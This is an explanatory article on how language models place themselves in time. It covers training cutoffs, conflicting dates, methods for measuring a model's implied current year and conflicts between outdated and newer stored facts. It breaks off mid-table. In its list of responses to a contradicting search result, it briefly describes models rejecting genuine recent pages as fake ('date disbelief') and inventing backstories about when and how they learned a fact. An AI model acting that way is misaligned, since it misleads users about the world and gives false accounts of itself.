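# How language models place themselves in time when new information contradicts what they learned

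## The dates involved when a model meets a correction

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text collected up to some date, and people then use it for months or years. The model does not change as the world does during that time, so newer facts can reach it only as text inside a conversation, from a user or a search tool. Some of that text contradicts what the model learned in training.

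In this example, A starts running a government agency in 2021. A developer collects text up to the end of December 2025 and trains a model on it in January 2026. On 1 March 2026, B replaces A. On 20 May, a newspaper publishes a profile of B that mentions the day B took office. On 10 October, a user asks the model who heads the agency, and a search tool finds the profile and gives it to the model. The model now has two possible answers, A from its training and B from the profile.

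### Four dates and six ways to confuse them

The event date is when something happened, which for B's appointment is 1 March. The publication date is when a text about it appeared, which is 20 May. The exposure time is when the model trained on a text. For everything the model learned about A, that is January 2026. The profile has no exposure time, because reading a page during a conversation is not training. The present date is the day of the question, 10 October. A model that confuses two of these dates gives a different wrong answer depending on which two it confuses.

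| Dates confused | Wrong answer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Event and publication | B became head on 20 May. | The day of the profile replaces the day of the appointment. |
| Event and exposure | A became head in January 2026. | The time of training replaces A's real appointment in 2021. |
| Event and present | B has taken over this week. | News to the model passes for news to everyone. |
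| Publication and exposure | My training data from May 2026 name B. | The date on the page becomes a date of learning. |
| Publication and present | B has been in the post for eleven weeks. | The count stops at 20 May, when it should run on to October. |
| Exposure and present | A is the head, and a page from May 2026 must be a mistake. | The model takes the time of its training for today. |

Some of these errors are much more serious than others. A reader can tolerate an appointment date that is eleven weeks off. Mistaking January for October is worse, because it gets the name wrong and makes good evidence look suspect. The claim about training data from May is right about the agency but wrong about the model, and a user has almost no way to check it.

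Researchers have sometimes had reason to treat the date a text was published and the date its facts were true as the same. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each training text so that the model could tie facts to times. For news articles, the label gave the year of publication. For statements such as which club a footballer plays for, it gave a year in which the statement was true. Because the labels use whole years and news is mostly about the year it appears in, the two dates rarely differ, though they would for a 2025 article about an appointment made in 2021.

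### How A gets into the model, and how B reaches it

Developers build a model in stages, the largest of which is pre-training. The model works through web pages, books and code, predicting at each step the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Nearly everything the model has learned about A comes from this stage. Dhingra and colleagues point out that training generally ignores information about when a document appeared. An article from 2022 that names A and one from 2025 therefore change the weights in the same way.

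Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. The developer supplies example requests with good answers, and training makes similar answers more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes training Claude Sonnet 5.5 in this order, with pre-training on large datasets to acquire language abilities and then "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. The later stages mostly shape a model's manner, including how readily it admits that its information may be old. But their examples are also text containing years and names, so they count as exposure too.

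Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. In the agency case, A is parametric knowledge. B comes from retrieval, in which a search tool or database gives the model text, called the retrieved passage, while it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the weights. Jozefiak (2026), in *How stale is your AI?*, a website that tracks the age of current models, points out that a model searching the web learns nothing from it. If the model doesn't search in the next conversation, it starts from A again.

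The weights contain no clock either, so today's date has to come from outside. It usually comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running a service puts before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps use this prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, through which other firms' software calls the model, so if a programmer using the API omits the date, the model has to infer it.

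Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains such a prompt. It gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and has a slot for the current date and time. It tells the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. This wording separates the exposure date from the present date, and confusing the two does the most damage in the agency case. A June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* says that for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats where web search is off.

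### The stated cutoff

The stated cutoff is the date when the developer says the training data end. For the model in the agency case, it is December 2025. A model is always used after its cutoff, because the developer must still train, test and release it after collecting the data. Jozefiak lists a gap of about four months between cutoff and release for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose data run to 30 April 2026 and which came out on 3 September. For Claude Fable 5.1 the gap was about two months, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was more than a year. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that the gap was shrinking over time.

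People keep using a model after its release, so the gap between its training data and the present keeps growing. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with data to August 2023, beside models with data to January 2026. Anyone who asked Opus 3 a question that month was using a model whose training data ended almost three years earlier.

A single stated date can also obscure the difference between two cutoffs. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* lists both for five of its seven models. The training data cutoff is the end date for all the training data, and the earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025 but is most reliable only through January 2025. The gap is one or two months for the other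 four models with both dates. A later table, in Anthropic's *Models overview* from April 2026, shows no gap for one model and five-month gaps for two others. Other developers publish less. Jozefiak could find a published cutoff for only 10 of 20 current models.

The cutoff date also may not cover all stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that it may refer only to pre-training data, while later user ratings add a little newer information to the model. If the developer in the agency case had kept gathering such ratings into March, a stray mention of B could have entered the weights of a model with a December cutoff. The weights cannot contain information from after the release date unless the developer updates them later.

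Errors in the other direction are more common. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stated cutoff describes the training data, not what the model retains. The effective cutoff, the date after which measured factual accuracy falls towards chance, can be much earlier. *Dated Data* (2024) and *LLMLagBench* (2025) offer ways to find where a model's knowledge ends.

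### Why the last months before a cutoff are thin

People keep writing about a month long after it ends. An appointment gets a few news reports in its first week, then appears for years in annual reports, interviews, encyclopedia entries and articles on other subjects. A model's training data therefore includes most of what people will ever write about 2019, but only a little of what they will write about the final weeks before its cutoff.

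Suppose, as an illustration, that people write 100 pages about each month while it lasts and 10 more in every month afterwards. A month that lies *k* months before the cutoff then has 100 + 10*k* pages in the training data, which is 580 pages for a month four years back, 160 for one half a year back and 100 for the last month. Real follow-up writing tails off and varies by subject, so the true curve has a different shape, but older months still have more pages as long as people keep writing about the past.

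Wikipedia articles can gain material for years after the events they describe. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) therefore used old revisions to build a stream of articles about COVID-19 in the order of events, beginning with the article on the virus as it stood on 29 February 2020. A model that trains on today's articles gets the early pandemic with several years of additions, but last month's events with hardly any.

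The same lag shows up in a full training set. The pre-training text of OLMo 2, an open family of models from the research institute Ai2, runs to December 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year occurs in the phrase "In [year]". The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. These peaks fall some thirteen to fifteen years before the end of the data, though mentions of a year are a rough measure of coverage and cannot distinguish between months.

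This is compatible with Dhingra and colleagues' observation that web collections hold more recent documents than old ones, which led them to expect models to do worse on the distant past. They counted documents by when someone wrote or updated them, so a 2023 page about a football season in 2010 counts as recent even though its subject is old. A model may well be weak on both the distant past and the recent past.

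Newly collected web data can also include a lot of old text. In the monthly web crawls used in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), only about 30–40% of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were return visits to pages that may or may not have changed. Ai2 notes that even a recent crawl can include outdated pages, and that removing near-duplicates can obscure which version of a page survives. A crawl from December 2025 would include many pages naming A that had not been updated since 2022. If a successor had replaced A that November, those pages would outnumber the few that named the successor.

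*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained models on 114 monthly crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, and repeatedly tested how well the models predicted the proper names in Wikipedia text from a given month. The models often did best on a month after training on crawls from years later. This happened even when the later training repeated none of the older crawls, so the improvement came from material in the newer ones. They suggest that part of the cause may be delay in the crawler's visits to Wikipedia, in which case some of the text already existed but had not been collected. The effect for a user is the same, because a model whose data stop in December is missing much of what later crawls would have added about the autumn.

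Thin coverage does not explain every outdated answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo 2 models, before any fine-tuning, for the latest holders of 18 recurring titles and offices. The models named the correct holder on 4% of prompts and an earlier holder on 81%. Some of the correct answers, such as the 2023 Nobel laureates, were only weeks or months old at the end of that year. Others, such as Joe Biden as US president, had been true for almost three years and must have appeared many times in the training text. These were small models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones should do better. But the missed presidents and chancellors suggest that models also have trouble choosing the latest of several facts they have learned.

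### What the model can do with the page about B

Faced with the profile on 10 October, a model can respond in five broad ways:

- It can ignore the page and answer that A heads the agency, as though the search had found nothing.
- It can reject the page as an error, a fiction or a test. When the ground for this is that the date seems impossible, the response is date disbelief: treating a true present date, or a document bearing it, as false. Google's Gemini 3 became the best-known example in November 2025, when it refused to accept what year it was.
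- It can treat the page as hypothetical and answer that B is the head "in this scenario", which leaves the user with the right name and no idea whether to rely on it.
- It can accept the page and date it correctly: B, since 1 March 2026.
- It can accept the page and add an invented backstory, meaning a date, a transition or an account of how it learned the fact that neither the page nor any reliable memory supports. "A retired in February, and my last update included B's appointment" is an example. B is right and everything else is made up.

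A model is sometimes right to reject a search result, because search tools do return spoofs, errors and planted pages. In date disbelief, however, the model rejects a page because its date is later than the training data. That isn't evidence against the page, since any genuine news from after training would also have a later date.

Without the page, the model should be less certain in its answer. Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1 to answer questions about current officeholders with its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be out of date, and point to web search. If the user only asserts that B has taken over and the model cannot search, Anthropic tells it to neither confirm nor deny the claim. Here, the model should name A as the head as of late 2025 and say that the post may have changed hands since.

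With the profile available, the model can say that B has headed the agency since 1 March 2026, according to a newspaper profile of 20 May. This gives the event date and the publication date separately. Because the profile is almost five months old by 10 October, a careful answer would add that the model cannot rule out a later change. If the user seems to expect A, the model may mention that its training data named A, but it should not say when it learned that or why A left. If the profile had omitted the day of the appointment, the model could say only that B was in the post by 20 May.

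## What year a model takes it to be

A model that receives a newspaper page from May 2026 needs some idea of today's date to judge whether the page is old, current or impossible. Without a date in the system prompt, it has to rely on its weights, which can yield more than one answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both the year a model gives when asked and the year implied by how it writes, for instance whether it uses the past tense for 2025. In a finished model the two years usually agree, but they come from different stages of training, and a change that shifts one often leaves the other unchanged.

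### Reading a year from verb tense

The associative current year is the year at which a model's choice of verb tense switches from past to present or future. To find it, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the opening "In 1960 there" and recorded how probable each possible next word was. They then repeated this for other years. If *p*(word) is the probability of a word after "In *y* there", the associative current year is the first year *y* in the range for which

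*p*(was) + *p*(were) < *p*(is) + *p*(are) + *p*(will)

The comparison counts present and future verbs together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. For example, "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". In each of the 13 models tested, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability, averaged over the years 1950 to 2050, so the comparison leaves out very little.

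Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

| Opening | was + were | is + are + will |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 there | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| In 2023 there | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| In 2024 there | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The present and future verbs first overtake the past ones at 2024, so the associative current year is 2024. That is also the real result for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training text ends in December 2023. The 1-billion-parameter version gives 2023.

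The result doesn't depend much on the wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and counted past and present verbs from a whole dictionary. They also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" compared with "The mood is celebratory in [year]". The shift appeared each time. In the verb-first sentences, though, both the past and present versions became more probable as the year neared the cutoff, then dropped sharply there. That test must therefore partly measure how often the training text mentions a year, regardless of tense.

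### How well tense finds the end of the training text

The 13 models were base models, meaning they had only been pre-trained. On average, the associative current year differed from the year their training data ended by 0.85 years. It matched that year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was one year late for one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this with the method from *Dated Data*, which uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The method takes monthly versions of Wikipedia articles and finds the month whose versions the model predicts best. Its average error was 2.71 years. The gap between the two methods is smaller for the five oldest models, whose data all end in September 2020. The perplexity method was only six months early on each of those, but three years or more early on the other eight.

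The gap between the perplexity method's estimate and the stated cutoff is only partly error. Newer web crawls still contain many old pages, so a model trained on text up to 2023 may have learned the 2019 version of an article best, and *Dated Data* set out to measure which version that is. But verb tense gives a better estimate of when the training text ends.

Adding a month to the prompt, as in "In 2023 March there", reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, which switched tense at January 2029, five years late. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

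The tense habit comes from pre-training. OLMo 2 trains first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs in samples of both. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other included any sentence with a year and one of the five verbs. They then applied the definition above to the raw counts, as if each table of counts were a model.

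| Source of the year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of year and verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' year and the counts all moved forward when the text changed. The models' year barely changed within each stage, and it persisted through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

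### The year a model states

A model's declarative current year is the year it gives when asked what year it is. The answer can depend on the wording, so van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, took the model's most probable answer to each, then averaged the answers and rounded the result to a whole year. Base models only continue text, so their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is". Fine-tuned models got questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

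Suppose a base model completes the ten sentences with 2010, 2011, 2012, 2015, 2016, 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023. The declarative current year is 2016, with a standard deviation of about four years. OLMo 2 7B was similar at the end of pre-training, averaging 2016 with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. The 1B model averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Both averages were well before 2023. Both models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 6%, so neither strongly favored one year.

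After supervised fine-tuning, however, both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60% for the 1B model and 52.5% for the 7B. Later training hardly changed the answer.

Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the example answers contain years, most often 2023. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model again, first removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The only year the resulting model gave was 2021, with a probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% for a model trained on the unaltered examples. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to produce a consistent year, though a slightly early one.

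Then they kept every example but shifted all four-digit numbers by a fixed amount. They made eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of them gave a year that matched the shift exactly, and the eighth was off by one year. The model shifted forward by 200 years gave the year as 2223. The one shifted back by 15 years gave it as 2008, although its pre-training text ran to 2023.

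This is a risk for developers who reuse old example conversations. A new base model trained on text about events in 2025 could still give the current year as 2023, because that was the usual year in the examples. Developers could not tell from the answer alone that the training text was more recent.

Commercial models also tend to give dates near their knowledge cutoffs. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) asked Claude and GPT models for today's date and compared their answers with cutoffs estimated from a quiz about dated events. The two were fairly well correlated. Shankar had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every request, so their answers can come from that date rather than from training. Anthropic's API does not insert the date.

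### What researchers found inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for that token. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched these lists in OLMo 2 7B for what links a year to a tense. They took pairs of sentence openings, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", and looked for a single number, computed from the list, that encoded the difference between them. If they had the right number, copying it from the 2040 sentence into the 1960 sentence should make the model continue with "will" instead of "was".

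They found such a number at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. It is a one-dimensional subspace, a single direction in the space of the list's possible values. Several checks suggest that the search procedure did not simply force this result. Copying a randomly chosen number gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, the share in which both sentences called for the same tense anyway. The search found nothing in a model with random weights. Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed.

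Copying from an arithmetic prompt such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" changed the tense more than 90% of the time in five early layers, even though 1789 is not a date there. The early layers seem to respond to any number that looks like a year. The effect faded in later layers, where the model presumably represents how the sentence uses the number.

To study the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues switched off parts of the same model, five layers at one token at a time, and measured how much its preference for a year prefix such as "202" changed. They used four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", with ten variants of each. The preference depended on roughly the same parts of the model across variants of one wording, but on different parts for different wordings. Switching off layers at the first token of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when that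 word had nothing to do with time. They attribute this to a known tendency of language models to direct attention to the first token whatever it is. In the tense task, switching off parts of the model did the most damage at the year itself in early layers and at the final word in late layers.

Researchers have identified a mechanism the model uses to get from a year to a tense, but no one has found a shared mechanism behind the answer "2023". The second finding is weaker, because a shared mechanism may still exist. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a single controlling number only in the tense task.

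### Three attempts to change the year

Anyone who updates an old model would want it to both state the new year and write as if it were that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on OLMo 2 1B: telling it the year, fine-tuning it on shifted years, and editing its weights directly.

Each test used the system prompt "The current year is [target year]", covering every year from 1900 to 2250. An ordinary fine-tuned model stated the right year in 50.7% of cases and was off by 6.82 years on average. A second model, fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" throughout, was right in 94.6% of cases and off by 0.45 years on average. It had learned to look for the year in the prompt, even though every training example had given it the same date.

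For that model, the associative current year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases, or six in total, and it stayed between 2019 and 2030. A tense switch fixed at one year could have matched only one target, so some targets near the end of the training data evidently did move it. Those targets matter most to a real user, who needs a shift of a year or two.

The shifted fine-tuning produced the eight models described above. For the weight edits, van Adrichem and colleagues used two established techniques that alter a small part of a model to change what it recalls. One rewrites a single fact, in this case the stated year, and the other rewrites many associations together, in this case the links between years and tenses. The table gives results for six of the eight target years. Each cell lists the stated year first and the tense year second, and the system-prompt column is for the model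 trained with a dated prompt.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
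| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years seems to work better for moderate shifts into the future than for shifts into the past. The tense year reached 2040 for a target of 2041 but stayed at 2020 for a target of 1988. However, a second measure from Van Adrichem and colleagues casts doubt on the 2040 result. It scores how well a model's tenses fit the target over the whole range of years, with the past tense before the target year and the present or future from then on. A perfect fit scores 0, and a model that gave both tenses equal odds for every year would score about 0.69. The model aimed at 2041 scored 1.24 and the one aimed at 2058 scored 1.52, because both get the tense badly wrong for many years even though they switch tense near the right one.

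Editing the tense associations worked much better on this measure, with scores of 0.10 or less. It brought the tense year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year had the opposite result. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no existing method updates both years together, but they tested each edit separately, so the obvious next experiment is to apply both to one model.

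They could test only the system prompt on larger and newer models, because fine-tuning or editing those would have taken more computing power than they had. These figures are the shares of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly, for models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family:

| Model | Stated year correct | Tense year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
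| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These results are messier than the ones from OLMo 2. Size doesn't predict success, and in two models the tense year followed the prompt slightly or considerably more often than the stated year did. Van Adrichem and colleagues read the table as confirming that prompts can't reliably move the tense year, which is fair, since no model succeeded on much more than half the targets. But the 27B Qwen model shifted its verbs to exactly the right year for 187 targets spread over three and a half centuries, so it is too strong to say that this model resists prompting. The much larger commercial models could behave differently.

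### Whether verb tense measures a belief about the present

There are good reasons not to read the associative current year as the year a model takes it to be, though that reading seems natural because the tense people use depends on when they are speaking.

Tables of verb counts give almost the same years as the models, though they contain no information about the current date. Web text comes from people writing at many different times. Someone in 2012 writes "In 2015 there will be", and someone in 2020 writes "In 2015 there were". To predict such text, a model needs to learn which tense usually follows each year. The switch from past to future tense falls near the end of the period the data cover, because nothing in the data was written later. The year of the switch therefore reflects when the text was written, and it would be the same whether a person used the model in 2024 or 2034.

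Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried replacing the year with an event. They used 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. If an idea of the present determined the tense, the models should have preferred the future tense for future events. Both OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics, and fine-tuning strengthened the preference. This result doesn't rule out an idea of the present, because small models may not recall when these events take place, and sentences that begin this way usually come from accounts written afterwards. It still shows that the tense effect depends on having a number in the prompt. The earlier questions about the latest holders of titles and offices didn't indicate a single year either.

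Van Adrichem and colleagues found a number inside the model that represents the year in the sentence, such as "1960" or "2040", and whether that year calls for a past verb. They did not find a separate place where the model keeps today's year and compares it with the year in the sentence.

On the other side, a fixed table of word frequencies could not have changed when the system prompt changed, and the tenses of several Gemma and Qwen models did. Failing to follow the prompt isn't always a fault, either. If someone tells a model that it is 1988 and then asks for a sentence about 2005, a model that has read thousands of pages about 2005 has good reason to use the past tense. Most of the 351 target years were dates that no honest user would supply. (Researchers do sometimes tell a model to answer as of a past date, to test forecasting.)

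The OLMo 2 results do not show a belief about the present in any useful sense. Such a belief would be a single estimate that responds to evidence and affects everything that depends on the date, including tense, people's ages and the answer to "what year is it?" The associative current year is better understood as a measurement of the pre-training text. The declarative current year is no more of a belief, since it followed the fine-tuning examples as far as 2223.

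A user who asks a model for the date and gets the right answer still cannot be sure that the model will use that date when it writes about events. In the agency case, a model whose system prompt gives the date as 10 October 2026 may state the year correctly and still write "in 2026 there will be a new head" about an appointment made in March.

### How a model without a clock should estimate the date

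The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models answered "2023" when nobody gave them a date. That was wrong for every user they ever had, because their training data ran to the end of that year. A model can do better by reasoning. It knows roughly when its training data end, and it knows that someone is using it. The present date must therefore be

cutoff + time from cutoff to release + time since release

Developers publish enough dates to estimate the middle term. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5* give the Claude dates below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and the release date is the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and Google's *Gemini models* give the Gemini cutoffs, and Google's API changelog lists both release dates. Where a developer gives only a month, the count starts from the last day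 of that month.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 155 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 291 |

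The gaps add up to 818 days, so the mean is 136 days, or about four and a half months.

If people use a model evenly for one year after its release, it has been out for six months on average when they use it. Adding the mean gap between cutoff and release puts the present about ten and a half months after the cutoff. The range runs from a little under two months, for someone using the model with the shortest gap in the table on release day, to almost 22 months, for someone using the model with the longest gap on the last day of the year.

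The model in the agency case has training data to the end of December 2025. Its best estimate of the current date is 15 November 2026, with a range from 23 February 2026 to 18 October 2027. The user's question arrives on 10 October 2026, about five weeks before the best estimate. If each of the six gaps is equally likely, there is about a 63% chance that the year is 2026, about a 37% chance that it is 2027, and no chance that it is still 2025, the last year in the training data.

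A cutoff in the middle of a year gives a less intuitive answer. For a model with data to the end of June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives the middle of May 2027. Averaged over a year of use, 2027 is the most likely year by a wide margin, but the model would have given the wrong year to anyone who used it between September and December 2026. The range matters more than the midpoint because a fixed guess stays the same as the date changes.

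The six gaps are a small and uneven sample. Half are for models from one company, and five of the models came out within three months of each other. Without Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the mean gap falls to three and a half months. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025. Counting from that earlier date makes its gap 19 months and raises the mean for all six models to almost seven. Adding Grok 4.6 to the original six models raises the mean by only about a week. xAI gives its cutoff as 1 February 2026 and Jozefiak lists its release as 12 August, a gap of just over six months.

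The time between cutoff and release can also vary among one developer's models with the same cutoff. In Anthropic's newest list, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have June 2026 cutoffs. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October.

The assumption that a model is used for one year is the least certain part of this estimate. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Fable 5 until at least a year after their release, so one year looks reasonable or even short. But Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, less than four months after launching it. Jozefiak's September 2026 list of current models still includes Meta's Llama 4, whose training data runs to August 2024. It was then more than 24 months past its cutoff, already outside the range calculated here. Anyone can download Llama 4 and keep running it, so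 it has no retirement date. The upper end of the range should therefore be a soft limit.

A model that estimates its training cutoff from its knowledge of recent events will probably place it too early, because its training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff. Shankar found that Claude Opus 5, with a stated cutoff of May 2026, seemed to have no more knowledge of recent events than earlier models with January cutoffs. If it estimated the current date by counting forward from January, the result would be four months too early, before any other errors. Developers can avoid this error by telling the model its cutoff.

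Any reliable date in the conversation should then narrow the range. In the agency case, the profile of B appeared on 20 May 2026, so the present can't be earlier than that. Ruling out the earlier dates cuts almost three months from the range, though it moves the best estimate from 15 November to 5 December, slightly further from the true date. If the user asks what year it is, the model can answer that it is probably 2026 and could be 2027. Once a trustworthy system prompt gives the date as 10 October 2026, the model should use that instead of its estimate.

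## Why an outdated fact can win when the newer one is also stored

The model in the agency case has nothing in its weights about B, because B took office after the training data ended. Suppose a user asks the same model who heads a second agency, which C headed from January 2019 until D took over on 1 March 2024. The model may answer C even though its training text runs to December 2025 and includes almost two years of pages that name D.

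The model may answer C instead of D because it never learned about D, or because it learned both names and gave C the higher probability. The test of recurring titles and offices by van Adrichem and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because a wrong name doesn't show whether the model had learned the right one.

If the model hasn't stored the name of the agency's newer head, someone has to supply it through a search tool or more training. If the model has stored the name but still answers with the older one, a different question may be enough, such as "As of June 2025, who was the head of the agency?" A developer who assumes that every outdated answer means the newer fact is missing may pay to train the model on facts it already has.

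More training can also damage the old fact, which is still the right answer for its own period. To avoid this, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trains the model on text containing the facts, then on pairs of better and worse answers. On a set of questions about facts that change, the method scored 0.982 out of 1 overall. For old facts with the period stated, the score rose from 0.782 to 0.954, while methods that edit the weights directly reached at most 0.303. The standard way of training on answer pairs reduced the overall score to 0.738. Most pairs differed only in style, so the training made the model less likely to give facts it had just learned. The training data included questions about the old facts, so the test measures whether a model picks the right fact for a period, which is harder than retaining the old fact.

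### When an outdated answer counts as a conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the second fault parametric temporal conflict. The model stores both an old fact and its replacement, can produce the newer one, and by default gives the older one. Their definition compares two names under two questions. Let *q* be the plain question, "Who is the head of the agency?", and let *c* be a cue that turns it into "As of June 2025, who was the head of the agency?" The date in the cue always falls within the newer holder's term. The model has a conflict if

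*P*(old | *q*) > *P*(new | *q*)

and

*P*(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ *P*(old | *q*, *c*)

The sign ≫ means "much greater than", though in the measurements any lead for the newer name was enough.

A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so comparing names by probability would favor those with fewer tokens. Hossain and colleagues therefore score a name by the average log-probability of its tokens. A score of 0 means certainty, and lower scores mean less likely names. If C's name has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.8, its score is −1.0.

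A filter then removes facts the model probably never learned. A fact is kept only if the newer name scores at least −3 under the dated question, a probability of about 5% per token. The scores below are invented. The first row is for the second agency, and the others are for similar offices where D replaced C.

| Record | C, plain | D, plain | C, dated | D, dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
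| Second agency | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.9 | Conflict |
| A small town | −3.9 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −4.0 | Newer fact missing |
| A football club | −1.0 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −2.5 | Kept, no conflict |
| A large company | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.8 | Kept, no conflict |

For the second agency, C leads by 0.4 on the plain question, and D leads by 0.5 when the question includes a date. D also leads on the dated question about the small town, but its score is −4.0, a probability of about 2% per token, so it could be a guess. The football club passes the filter, but C leads on both questions. That model may well have stored D, but adding a date doesn't make D the top answer.

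The filter is more lenient than the 5% suggests. If a name has two tokens and the second follows almost automatically from the first, it can pass with log-probabilities of −6 and 0, even though the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.25%. Hossain and colleagues also tried other cutoffs. Conflicts made up 6.9% to 13.9% of the remaining records with a cutoff of −2, and 3.1% to 8.7% with a cutoff of −4.

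### How common conflicts are

Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 changes of office-holder that took place between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes cover five kinds of post: head of state (183 records), chief executive (208), head of government, head coach and chairperson. Each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, and the recorded end of their term was no more than 60 days from the recorded start of their successor's. A program applied these rules, and the researchers had not finished checking 200 records by hand when they published.

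They tested four base models: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, one from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts | Conflicts as a share of those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 101 | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 248 | 7.1% |
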